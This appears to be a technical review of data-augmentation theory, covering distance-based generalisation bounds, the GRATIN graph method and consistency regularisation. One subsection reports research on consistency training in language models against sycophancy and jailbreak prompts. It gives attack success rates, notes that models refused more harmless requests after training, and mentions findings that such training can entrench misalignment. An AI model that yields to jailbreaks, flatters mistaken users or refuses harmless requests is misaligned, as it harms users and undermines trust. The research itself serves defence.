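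Minimising the pairwise distance would produce a bad augmentation. If the training values are 0, 5 and 10, samples that copy them in equal proportions have a divergence of 0 and a pairwise distance of 4.4. An augmentation that always returns 5 lowers the distance to 3.3, but its divergence is infinite and the new examples have no variety.

### A Wasserstein bound for sampled representations

With a Wasserstein distance, the theory fits the method better. Suppose that the hidden layers and the mixtures come from separate data, so that they are already fixed when the final layer is trained on $N$ further graphs. The originals and the samples each get half of the weight. The augmented loss on a graph with representation $h$ and label $y$ is then

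$$\bar\ell(f,(h,y))=\tfrac12\,\ell(f,(h,y))+\tfrac12\,m_y(f),$$

where $m_y(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ on the mixture for class $y$. This second part is the same for every graph in a class, so it can correlate with random signs only through a surplus of one sign within a class. For 1,000 graphs in two equal classes, its complexity before the factor of one half is at most 0.018.

Let $W_c$ be the Wasserstein distance between the mixtures and the representations of new graphs, computed within each class and averaged over the classes. Only half of the weight is on samples, so the largest difference $\Gamma$ between ordinary and augmented risk is at most $LW_c/2$. The excess-risk bound becomes

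$$\text{risk}(\hat f)-\text{risk}(f^*)\le\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+0.018+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+LW_c.$$

Without augmentation, the first two terms would be $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F)$. If the complexity is 0.10, sampling lowers the bound as long as $LW_c$ is below 0.082, so a good fit does help in this version.

GRATIN doesn't meet the conditions, because it uses the same graphs to train the hidden layers, fit the mixtures and train the final layer. If a mixture had one extremely narrow Gaussian on each training vector, sampling would only repeat the training set and bring no gain. More realistic mixtures smooth the training vectors, but they still contain no information from other graphs.

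The shared hidden layers are a further difficulty, because they have adapted to the training graphs and may separate their classes more cleanly than those of new graphs. Suppose that along one direction the training vectors of two classes have means 3 and −3 and standard deviation 1, while those of new graphs have means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 2. About 0.1 per cent of the training vectors then lie on the wrong side of zero, compared with 31 per cent of the new ones. Because the mixtures are fitted to the training vectors, the class-conditional distance is at least 2, however good the fit. Training the hidden layers on one part of the data and the rest of the model on another would remove this problem but leave fewer graphs for each.

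Sampling may still be useful as a regulariser for the final layer. Because this layer is linear, the approximation by Dao and colleagues applies directly to each Gaussian: the average loss over samples is roughly the loss at the Gaussian's mean plus a penalty on the variance of the score. With the logistic loss, a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the loss at the mean is about 0.13 and the penalty is about 0.05. Retraining thus favours weights that are small in the directions in which members of a class differ. This explanation does not require samples to be close to particular graphs.

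### Accuracy on five datasets

Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GRATIN by ten-fold cross-validation. Each fold used 80 per cent of the graphs for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. They used a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), both with two layers. Among the datasets, IMDB-BIN and IMDB-MUL contain social networks, while MUTAG, PROTEINS and DD contain molecules.

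They compared it with five other augmentations. DropEdge and DropNode delete random edges or nodes, and SubMix combines parts of different graphs. G-Mixup estimates a random-graph model for each class and samples from mixtures of these models, and GeoMix is the slow interpolation method. The table gives the mean test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over folds in brackets:

| Dataset and network | No augmentation | GRATIN | Best of the other five |
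|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BIN, GCN | 73.00 (4.94) | 71.00 (4.40) | 74.00 (3.44), DropNode |
| IMDB-MUL, GCN | 47.73 (2.64) | 49.82 (4.26) | 49.80 (4.71), GeoMix |
| MUTAG, GCN | 73.92 (5.09) | 76.05 (6.47) | 88.77 (5.71), G-Mixup |
| PROTEINS, GCN | 69.99 (5.35) | 70.97 (5.07) | 70.07 (3.86), DropEdge |
| DD, GCN | 69.69 (2.89) | 71.90 (2.81) | 70.11 (4.48), SubMix |
| IMDB-BIN, GIN | 70.30 (3.66) | 71.70 (4.24) | 72.50 (4.98), SubMix |
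| IMDB-MUL, GIN | 48.53 (4.05) | 49.20 (2.06) | 48.13 (2.12), SubMix |
| MUTAG, GIN | 83.42 (11.82) | 88.83 (5.02) | 87.77 (7.48), G-Mixup |
| PROTEINS, GIN | 69.54 (3.61) | 71.33 (5.04) | 70.44 (2.58), SubMix |
| DD, GIN | 68.00 (3.18) | 68.61 (4.62) | 69.01 (3.95), DropNode |

Training with GRATIN gave higher accuracy than training without augmentation in nine of the ten comparisons, and the highest accuracy of all methods in six. The average gain across all ten, including the drop on IMDB-BIN, was 1.5 percentage points. Nine gains out of ten would be unusual if GRATIN had no effect, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because the two networks share datasets.

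Most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. Each IMDB-BIN test fold has 100 graphs, so at a true accuracy of 71 per cent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points, about what the experiment found. If the folds are treated as independent, the two-point loss on IMDB-BIN is about one standard error. All methods used the same splits, so fold-by-fold differences could give a more precise comparison, but the tables contain only means and spreads.

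The largest gain is 5.4 points, on MUTAG with GIN, but the strength of the evidence for it depends on a standard deviation that differs between versions of the work. In the thesis, Abbahaddou reports the same accuracy without augmentation, but with a standard deviation of 2.12 instead of 11.82. The gain is 1.3 standard errors with the larger figure and 3.1 with the smaller one. MUTAG has only 188 graphs, so a single test graph changes accuracy by about five points.

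On MUTAG with GCN, G-Mixup was almost 13 points more accurate than GRATIN, a difference of nearly five standard errors and one of the clearest in the experiments. G-Mixup isn't reliable either, as it lowered accuracy on DD by 8.5 points with the same network.

Abbahaddou and colleagues report results on two larger datasets. On COLLAB, GRATIN raised GIN's accuracy from 77.80 to 79.08 per cent, though SubMix reached 80.98. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, GIN did best with no augmentation, at 51.85 per cent compared with 51.53 with GRATIN.

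GRATIN creates one vector per graph and reuses it, while methods such as DropEdge normally generate new copies in each pass. To test whether this matters, Abbahaddou and colleagues restricted DropEdge, DropNode and SubMix to a single copy per graph. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 30 comparisons and rose in the other ten, although they describe a significant drop. On DD with GIN, all three single-copy methods scored at least 70 per cent, above GRATIN's 68.61.

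The main tables also lack a control for the second round of training. Retraining the final layer for 100 passes while the hidden layers stay fixed might change accuracy even without new vectors. A fair control would retrain the final layer on the original vectors alone.

### Other ways to sample the vectors

In an ablation study, Abbahaddou and colleagues changed only how GRATIN models the vectors. They tried a Bayesian way to fit the Gaussian mixture, a copula (which models each dimension separately and then their dependence), a generative adversarial network, and kernel density estimation, which puts a small density, the kernel, around each training vector and adds these densities up.

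| Model of the vectors, with GCN | IMDB-BIN | IMDB-MUL | MUTAG | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, EM | 71.00 | 49.82 | 76.05 | 70.97 | 71.90 |
| Gaussian mixture, Bayesian | 71.00 | 49.53 | 76.05 | 70.97 | 71.64 |
| Adversarial network | 70.60 | 48.80 | 75.52 | 69.98 | 66.26 |
| Copula | 69.80 | 47.13 | 74.44 | 65.04 | 65.70 |
| Kernel density | 55.90 | 39.53 | 66.64 | 59.56 | 58.66 |

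Kernel density estimation did worst on every dataset with both networks. With GCN, its accuracy was 7 to 17 points lower than with no augmentation, and on IMDB-BIN, which has two classes, it was close to random guessing. GRATIN's ability to approximate any density therefore can't explain its results, since a kernel density estimate can do so too, given enough data and a narrow kernel.

The width of the kernel may be the reason. In 32 dimensions, a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation $b$ in each direction moves a sample about $5.6b$ from its training vector, with equal spread in directions that separate the classes and directions that do not. By contrast, a mixture fitted by EM adapts its covariance to the data. If kernel width is the reason, the samples would lie too far from the class they are meant to represent, in line with a Wasserstein bound, but the ablation reports no distances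 that could confirm this.

With GIN, the differences between the remaining models were small. On MUTAG, the EM mixture and the adversarial network had the same mean (88.83) and standard deviation (5.02), probably because these two very different generators led to the same number of correct answers in each fold. The details of the samples may matter little there, which makes the missing control more important.

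### Influence functions

Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate how much each sampled vector helps, using *influence functions*. These approximate, without retraining the model, how a test loss would change if the training objective gave a small weight $\varepsilon$ to an extra example.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the training loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of this loss at $\hat\theta$. Adding $\varepsilon$ times the loss on a new example $\tilde z$ moves the minimum to a point where the two gradients cancel. To first order, the parameters change by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\tilde z)$. The chain rule then gives the effect on a test example:

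$$\frac{d\,\ell(z_{\text{test}})}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\tilde z).$$

Suppose a one-parameter model estimates a mean with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. If the training mean is 2, then $\hat\theta=2$ and $H=1$. A new example at 5 has gradient −3, and a test example at 3 has gradient −1, so the derivative is −3. Adding the new example moves the estimate up towards 3 and lowers the test loss. The *influence score* of a sampled vector is minus the average of this derivative over the test set, so a positive score means the vector helps.

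On MUTAG and PROTEINS, GRATIN's samples had a positive effect on both GCN and GIN. On DD, many samples had positive scores with GCN, but the scores with GIN were close to zero. This agrees with the accuracy gains on DD, which were 2.2 points with GCN and 0.6 with GIN.

Abbahaddou attributes the near-zero scores to saturation. Graphs in DD have 284 nodes on average, and GIN sums over neighbours without normalising, which can produce very long vectors and predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. With a logistic loss, if a vector is correctly classified with a logit of 20, its gradient is multiplied by about two billionths. Histograms of GIN's predictions on DD confirm that nearly all are extremely confident.

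This explanation is incomplete because saturation also makes $H$ small, and the formula divides by $H$. If a test graph is confidently misclassified, its own gradient is large, and the two small factors can roughly cancel. GIN misclassified about 32 per cent of the test graphs in DD, so saturation alone doesn't force the average influence to zero.

Influence scores can also be used to filter samples. Abbahaddou and colleagues ranked the sampled vectors by influence and removed those with the lowest scores first. Test accuracy rose until they had removed a large share of the samples, and it dropped sharply when none were left. The figure comes from a single training run. It suggests that many of GRATIN's samples are useless or harmful, even though they all come from the same mixtures and the pairwise bound does not distinguish between them.

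### Training on corrupted graphs

In another experiment, Abbahaddou and colleagues randomly added or removed edges in the training graphs, equal to 10 or 20 per cent of the total, and left the test graphs intact. They used GCN on four datasets and included NoisyGNN, a method designed for robustness. GRATIN had the highest accuracy in all eight cases:

| Dataset | GRATIN, 10% | Best other, 10% | GRATIN, 20% | Best other, 20% |
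|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BIN | 72.80 | 72.20 | 73.10 | 70.90 |
| IMDB-MUL | 49.36 | 49.20 | 49.53 | 48.86 |
| PROTEINS | 70.61 | 70.25 | 70.32 | 69.99 |
| DD | 68.68 | 68.42 | 69.01 | 67.31 |

Most of the margins are below one point, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points across folds. The consistency is still notable, especially as several other methods got much worse. For example, G-Mixup's accuracy on DD fell from 61.20 per cent on clean training data to 51.26 and then 43.71.

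The experiment has no results for a network trained on corrupted graphs without augmentation. GRATIN's high accuracy might therefore come from GCN being robust to corruption, and the other methods might score lower because they reduce that robustness. On IMDB-BIN, GRATIN did better with 20 per cent corruption (73.10) than on clean data (71.00), and about as well as the network without augmentation on clean data (73.00). Corruption is unlikely to have improved the graphs, so a two-point difference on this dataset is probably noise.

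### The missing measurement of distance

None of these experiments tests the link between distance and generalisation. No table or figure compares a measured distance with the generalisation gap, and the accuracy tables leave out training accuracy, which is needed to calculate the gap.

The experiment that comes closest uses a *configuration model*, which augments the graphs themselves. It breaks each edge into two half-edges with probability $r$ and reconnects the half-edges at random, so every node keeps the same number of edges. Abbahaddou and colleagues give $|\mathcal E|r^2$ as an upper bound on the expected distance between adjacency matrices, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the average number of edges. This bound is too low. With 100 edges and $r=0.1$, it equals 1, but the procedure breaks about ten edges and creates about ten others. Because each edge appears twice in the matrix, the sum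 of the absolute changes is close to 40.

The configuration model gave higher accuracy than no augmentation in six of ten comparisons, and its average gain over all ten was 0.2 points. On DD with GIN it reached 71.61 per cent, three points above GRATIN. Abbahaddou and colleagues see its competitive results as support for their theorem, but they report only one accuracy for each dataset and network. Testing the theorem would require measuring the distance and the gap at several values of $r$.

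A similar test would be easy in the hidden layer. One could move each training vector a fraction $s$ of the way towards its sampled partner, increase $s$ from 0 (no augmentation) to 1 (GRATIN's samples), and record the training and test losses. The pairwise distance is proportional to $s$, but the Wasserstein distance can rise and then fall, because vectors halfway between two clusters may not resemble those of any real graph. The results could show which distance predicts the gap between training and test loss.

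Abbahaddou's thesis is the most direct follow-up, but it repeats the paper's main experiments without adding such a test. It does qualify the advice to keep the distance small, adding that the copies also need enough diversity to change the Rademacher complexity. *Diffusion-Guided Graph Data Augmentation* (Marrium, 2025) also generates graph data through a latent space, but uses an autoencoder and a diffusion model instead of Gaussian mixtures. Its evaluation is much broader, covering 30 existing methods, 12 datasets, and robustness to corruption and adversarial attacks.

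## Training a network to bring original and augmented representations together

When distance is measured between representations $h(x)$, the distance term $L_2\,\mathbb E\|h(Tx)-h(x)\|$ depends on both the network and the augmentation. A developer can lower the distance by choosing a weaker augmentation, but this loses some of the gain from averaging. Alternatively, the developer can keep the augmentation and use *consistency regularisation*, which trains the lower layers to map an original and its augmented copy to nearly the same vector.

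### A penalty in place of extra data

Let $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iM}$ be augmented copies of the training input $x_i$. Consistency training minimises the loss on the originals plus a penalty on the distance between representations:

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(f,(x_i,y_i))+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^M\|h(x_i)-h(x_{ij})\|^2.$$

Ordinary augmentation adds the copies to the training set with the original labels:

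$$\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(f,(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^M\ell(f,(x_{ij},y_i)).$$

The penalty doesn't use labels, so it can include unlabelled examples, but it also doesn't push the network towards correct predictions. If a network gives the same class probabilities for a photograph and its augmented copy, with 0.6 for the correct class, a penalty on the difference between outputs is zero. The classification loss on both images would still push the probability of the correct class up.

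The two objectives are similar. With the squared loss, adding augmented data already penalises the variance of the scores across copies, but the weight of that penalty is fixed. A separate penalty lets the developer choose the weight $\lambda$.

### Error rates in linear regression

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare the two procedures in a setting where they can calculate the error exactly. The inputs $x_i$ are $d$-dimensional, and both they and their augmented copies are fixed. Each label $y_i$ is $\langle\theta^*,x_i\rangle$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prediction serves as the representation. The augmentation leaves the true prediction unchanged, so $\lambda$ can go to infinity, which forces the fitted predictor to make the same prediction for each original and its copies.

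Let $k$ be the number of independent directions in which copies differ from originals. Exact agreement removes these directions from the problem and leaves $d-k$ free parameters. Least squares with $p$ free parameters has an expected excess risk of $p\sigma^2/N$, so the results are

$$\text{consistency: }\frac{(d-k)\,\sigma^2}{N},\qquad\text{added data: }\frac{(d-k+k')\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

with $k'$ between 0 and $k$. Both formulas average the risk over originals and copies.

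In one of their simulations, $d=30$, $N=50$ and $\sigma=1$, and only the first five coordinates affect the label. The augmentation doubles some of the other coordinates and flips the sign of the rest. If it changes all 25 irrelevant coordinates, consistency training has an excess risk of $5/50=0.10$. The result for added data depends on the kind of change. If the coordinates of the training inputs are exactly uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the numbers are:

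| Change to the 25 irrelevant coordinates | Consistency | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| All change sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 change sign, 20 double | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| All double | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Noise in the labels gives every irrelevant coordinate some weight. When $x$ and $-x$ have the same label, their contributions to the weight cancel, and least squares sets it to zero. When $x$ and $2x$ have the same label, the weight only shrinks to 0.6 times what it would be without augmentation.

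Part of the difference comes from also measuring the risk on the copies, where the doubled coordinates magnify any error. In the middle row, the excess risk on the originals alone is 0.24 for added data, 0.10 for consistency training and 0.60 for no augmentation.

The top row is an instance of a more general result, because an original and its sign-flipped copy form the complete orbit of a group. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) study linear networks with squared loss and a finite cyclic group of length-preserving transformations. They prove that training on all copies, without a penalty, has the same optimum as a network that is invariant by construction. The optimum with a penalty approaches this solution as the penalty's weight goes to infinity.

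They also trained a small linear network on 1,000 handwritten digits with all four right-angle rotations. The part of the weights that responded to rotation tended to zero with added data but not with a finite penalty. The advantage that Yang and colleagues found therefore applies to incomplete sets of copies, which are usual in practice.

### When the augmentation changes the label

Suppose the label is $y=x$, the inputs have mean square 1, and the augmentation adds independent noise with variance 1 to each input but keeps the label. Training on the original and augmented examples together gives a slope of $2/3$ instead of 1. The excess risk on ordinary inputs is $1/9$, and more examples do not reduce it.

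Consistency training gives a slope of $1/(1+\lambda)$. It uses labels only on the original examples, where they are correct, so the slope tends to 1 if $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the excess risk of consistency training goes to zero with the best $\lambda$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ in their proof. Their lower bound for added data contains a bias that does not depend on $N$. Because the first result is an upper bound and the second is a lower bound, together they show that consistency training has the lower actual risk for large samples.

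The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yang and colleagues tune $\lambda$ but give each copy the same weight as an original. In the example, giving the copies a weight that shrinks as the sample size grows would also bring the slope to 1. The best $\lambda$ depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so in practice a developer has to find it by validation.

### Neural networks and CIFAR-100

For networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, Yang and colleagues require equal hidden representations for originals and copies. They bound the excess risk by a multiple of $\sqrt{(d-k)/N}$. For added data they give a rate of

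$$\max\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{d}{(M+1)N}},\;\sqrt{\frac{d-k}{N}}\Big\}.$$

With 100 input dimensions, one copy per example and 99 disturbed directions, the rate for added data is about seven times as high. But that rate comes from an informal argument, not a proven lower bound, so the real difference could be smaller.

They also give a bound for deep classifiers in which the number of labelled examples needed grows with $K\ln K$ for $K$ classes, and not with the size of the network. The network's size affects only how many unlabelled examples are needed to ensure that predictions rarely differ between augmented copies of an example. The bound requires augmentations that never change the true label and that connect enough examples of each class through shared copies.

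The experiments used 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, 100 per class, and a moderately sized image network. The penalty was the distance between the network's predictions for original and augmented images, not between their hidden vectors. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent without augmentation. Adding seven augmented copies per image raised it to 69.4 per cent, and the best penalty raised it further to 70.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from the copies. Penalty weights of 5 and 10 did about equally well, but weights of 1 and 20 did worse than adding the copies without a penalty.

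The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for different augmentations with $\lambda=10$. Each figure is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points.

| Augmentation | Added data | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy per image | 67.92 | 70.06 |
| 3 copies | 69.04 | 70.77 |
| 7 copies | 69.25 | 70.74 |
| 15 copies | 69.30 | 70.31 |
| 1 transformation per copy | 68.56 | 70.66 |
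| 2 transformations in a row | 69.32 | 70.65 |
| 5 transformations | 69.97 | 70.01 |
| 10 transformations | 69.66 | 68.95 |

As the theory predicts, the penalty helps most when there are few copies. One copy with the penalty was better than fifteen without it. Ten transformations in a row make many images hard to recognise, and in that case consistency training did worse than added data. The theorem on changed labels assumes the best $\lambda$ for each augmentation, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. With each method at its best setting, the penalty gives an advantage of 0.8 points.

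### A bound made of quantities that training can reduce

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, start from a stricter notion of risk. They count an example as an error if *any* transformation in a chosen set makes the model misclassify it. This robust risk is never below the ordinary risk, so a limit on one is a limit on both. They bound it in stages, and each stage needs more assumptions:

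| What the bound contains | Assumptions added |
|---|---|
| Training error under the worst transformation of each example | Transformations keep labels and keep examples independent. A standard generalisation bound applies. The worst-case distribution is the same for the training error as for the risk. |
| Training error on originals, plus the distance between outputs for each original and its worst copy | The output for a copy is closer to the output for its own original than to that for any other example. A technical condition links errors to the cross-entropy loss. |
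| The same with two transformations only | Two extreme transformations, such as rotations by 0° and 60°, produce the output distributions that are furthest apart. Some transformation in the set has the average training error of these two. |

Under the closeness assumption, the pairwise distance between outputs equals the Wasserstein distance. If every copy is nearest to its own original, matching each copy with its original gives the smallest possible total distance.

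The technical condition is a serious problem because part of it requires the network to give the correct class a probability of at least 1 under every transformation. Since no probability exceeds 1, it would have to be exactly 1, and there would be no errors to bound. Wang and colleagues report that over 74 per cent of examples meet the condition in an ordinary model, but the proof works only if all of them do. The printed bound also adds up the distances instead of averaging them. With 10,000 images and a distance of 0.01 for each, the penalty would be 100, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

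The idea survives without these assumptions if the loss is $1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Let $g(x)$ be the vector of *logits*, the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. When the logits move by some Euclidean distance, $p_y$ changes by at most $\sqrt2/4$, or about 0.36, times that distance. An average distance is also at most the square root of the average squared distance, so

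$$\frac1N\sum_i\max_T\big(1-p_{y_i}(Tx_i)\big)\le\frac1N\sum_i\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)+0.36\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i\max_T\|g(Tx_i)-g(x_i)\|^2}.$$

If the average loss on originals is 0.05 and the mean squared distance is 0.04, the worst-case training loss is at most 0.12. The standard bound then extends this to new examples by adding a term for the complexity of the worst-case losses and the usual deviation term.

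This version supports the penalty that Wang and colleagues recommend in practice, the squared distance between logits. Their own theorem uses the sum of absolute differences between probabilities. They switched to the squared distance because absolute values are harder to optimise by gradient descent, and they acknowledge that it doesn't match their theorem.

### Accuracy and invariance

Wang and colleagues also devised a test of invariance. They apply $t$ transformations to all test images of one class and pool the results. For each image in the pool, they find its $t$ nearest neighbours by network output and record the share that come from the same original image. The minimum score is $1/t$, because an image counts as its own neighbour.

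One test used rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The networks were trained with copies rotated either by 60 degrees only or by whichever angle gave the highest loss. Accuracies are in per cent, and "robust" means accuracy under the worst rotation.

| Training | MNIST: accuracy / robust / invariance | CIFAR-10: accuracy / robust / invariance |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 99.2 / 28.9 / 0.21 | 70.1 / 8.7 / 0.50 |
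| 60° copies, no penalty | 99.0 / 93.6 / 0.58 | 73.8 / 44.0 / 0.62 |
| 60° copies, penalty | 99.3 / 95.3 / 0.65 | 68.2 / 51.7 / 0.85 |
| Worst copies, no penalty | 94.7 / 94.0 / 0.64 | 71.4 / 60.1 / 0.92 |
| Worst copies, penalty | 99.4 / 98.8 / 0.93 | 76.1 / 64.9 / 0.92 |

On MNIST, networks with similar robust accuracy can have very different invariance scores, so a correct label on every copy does not imply similar outputs. The penalty raised robust accuracy in all four comparisons but did not always help with other transformations. When the augmentation changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, adding the penalty to worst-case training lowered robust accuracy from 67.1 to 63.3 per cent and invariance from 0.48 to 0.37. Wang and colleagues tried nine penalty weights and picked the one with the best worst-case accuracy, which favours the penalised networks.

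*Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) revises their earlier study, with three runs per setting and stronger CIFAR-10 networks. With 60-degree copies, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 49.0 to 51.1 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.1 to 78.1 per cent. Invariance rose only from 0.546 to 0.552, so the large gain in the earlier table did not carry over to the stronger networks.

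The revision compares six ways to measure the distance. On CIFAR-10, training with the squared distance gave the highest robust accuracy for texture, rotation and contrast. Its lead over absolute differences was at most 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs in two of the three cases, so the choice between these two seems to matter little.

### Collapse, scale and class separation

A network can bring the penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same vector, but then it can't tell the classes apart. With ten equally common classes, it can do no better than give each a probability of 0.1, for a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. The loss on labelled originals normally prevents this, but Wang and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty pushes a network towards identical vectors. Without labels, this can happen if the network is trained on the penalty alone, so contrastive learning also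 pushes the representations of different examples apart.

One experiment in the 2020 study may contain a collapse. A network trained with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence scored exactly 9.80 per cent on MNIST under every texture change. The test set has 980 zeros among its 10,000 digits, so the network probably answered "0" every time. In the revision, the same penalty has a mean accuracy of 68.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 41, which is what two normal runs and one such failure would produce. A numerical breakdown in training could also make a network answer "0" every time.

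Shrinking the hidden vectors is harder to notice because it need not reduce accuracy. Dividing them by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the bound unchanged but lowers the squared penalty by a factor of 100. Unless something limits the upper layers' weights, training can make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the network any more consistent.

Applying the penalty to the logits offers some protection against shrinking, since no adjustable layer follows that could scale them back up. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other, its probability is 0.98 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.02. Shrinking the difference to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.51. The lack of this protection may be one reason why Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the penalty one layer below the logits.

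A distance between representations therefore means little until one compares it with the distance between classes:

| | Original to copy | Between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Network B has the smaller distance between original and augmented representations, but that distance is larger relative to the separation between classes. This affects the bound through $L_2$, the Lipschitz constant of the layers above. For a given label, the loss should be near 0 at representations of the right class and near 1 at those of another class. If the two classes' representations are a distance $s$ apart, $L_2$ must be about $1/s$ or more. The distance term $L_2\,\mathbb E\|h(Tx)-h(x)\|$ is then at least about 0.1 for network A and 0.5 for network B.

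The 2020 study tested the closeness assumption on 1,000 digits and their copies rotated by 60 degrees. The total distance between the network's outputs for the originals and the copies was 217,968 after training without augmentation, 42,237 with added copies, and 1,084 with the penalty and worst-case copies. Uniformly shrinking all outputs could also reduce this distance, but it would not change the share of copies whose nearest neighbour is their own original. That share rose from 0.5 to 15 and then 99.9 per cent, so uniform shrinking alone cannot explain the results.

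### Consistency training in language models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of consistency to language models. The original is a plain prompt, and the copy adds something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's mistaken opinion or text designed to make the model comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak").

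Their activation method penalises the squared distance between internal activations on the two prompts. The activations on the plain prompt come from the model before training and stay fixed. This prevents the simple forms of collapse and shrinking, because the model must preserve the scale of the fixed activations and the differences between prompts to match them. The penalty's weight still depends on the scale of the activations. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives activation magnitudes of 100 to 300 and more, and multiplies the penalty by $10^{-4}$, so a difference of 100 in one coordinate contributes 1 before averaging.

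The output method trains the model to give the altered prompt the same response it gave to the plain one. Both methods reduced agreement with users' wrong opinions by similar amounts. However, when Irpan and colleagues tracked the activations of one model, Gemma 3 4B, the distance between its activations on the two prompts rose during output training. A model can therefore behave consistently without a small distance between representations, since later layers can learn to ignore the difference.

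Output training protected against jailbreaks much better than activation training did. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time after output training and 38.1 per cent after activation training. The model also refused more harmless requests after output training, answering 75.5 per cent of them compared with 88.3 per cent after activation training.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests two other measures of distance: the cosine distance between hidden vectors, which ignores their length, and a divergence between attention weights. Both were competitive with the earlier methods. With cosine distance, a network can't reduce the loss by shrinking its vectors, but it can still collapse by pointing them all in the same direction.

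A low penalty also doesn't show that the model behaves well on the originals. The bound has a separate term for the loss on originals, and perfect consistency only gives the copies the same loss. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain form.

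## Why augmented examples can also lie too close to the originals

An augmented copy that is identical to its original adds nothing to the training set, even though the excess-risk bound with the pairwise distance is smallest with no augmentation. Linear regression gives the simplest explanation of how moving augmented examples farther from the originals can help.

### New directions in linear regression

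In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study ridge regression, which minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ on the weights. They assume the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, so the examples span only part of the input space. Fitting them can't determine the true weights $\beta$ in the remaining directions. An augmented copy helps if it lies outside the span and has the right label.

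Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, so $\beta=(1,1)$, and the only training example is $(1,0)$ with label 1. With $\lambda=0.01$, ridge regression gives weights of 0.99 and 0. The second weight is wrong because the example's second coordinate is zero.

Now move the example to $(1-t,t)$, which preserves the label for any $t$. Wu and colleagues don't add this copy as it stands. They add only the part outside the span, $(0,t)$, and subtract from the label what the original example already explains, which leaves a label of $t$. The second weight then becomes $t^2/(t^2+0.02)$:

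| $t$ | Distance from the original | Second weight (true value 1) | Squared error of both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.0008 |

Even the copy with $t=0.02$ lies outside the span, but the penalty cancels nearly all of its effect.

For a large number of examples $N$, Wu and colleagues prove that adding one such copy reduces the squared error of the weights by about

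$$\frac{2\langle z,\beta\rangle^2}{\lambda N},$$

where $z$ is the part of the copy outside the span. Doubling $z$ quadruples the gain. The result needs a strong enough signal in the new direction, because the copy inherits the noise in its original's label. The gain disappears once the originals span the whole space, since $z$ is then zero. Wu and colleagues also warn that adding whole copies, instead of only the part outside the span, doesn't always reduce the error.

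They looked for a similar effect in small neural networks on MNIST. For each augmentation they trained nine networks from different random starts. They measured missing information by the share of digits that the majority of the nine got wrong, and variance by disagreement with the majority. Rotations lowered the majority's error from 1.52 to 1.08 per cent and disagreement from 0.95 to 0.77 per cent. The networks therefore seem to gain information, as the theory predicts, but variance falls as well. In simulations of regression on random features, *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) attributes the gains mainly to lower variance. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* finds that augmentation can do harm in ridge regression, even in one dimension.

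Wu and colleagues used their theorem to choose which augmented images to train on. They generated several augmented copies of each image and trained on those with the highest loss, reasoning that a large $\langle z,\beta\rangle^2$ goes with a high loss. When they kept one of four copies per image, a large image network reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.3 per cent for RandAugment, which picks transformations at random.

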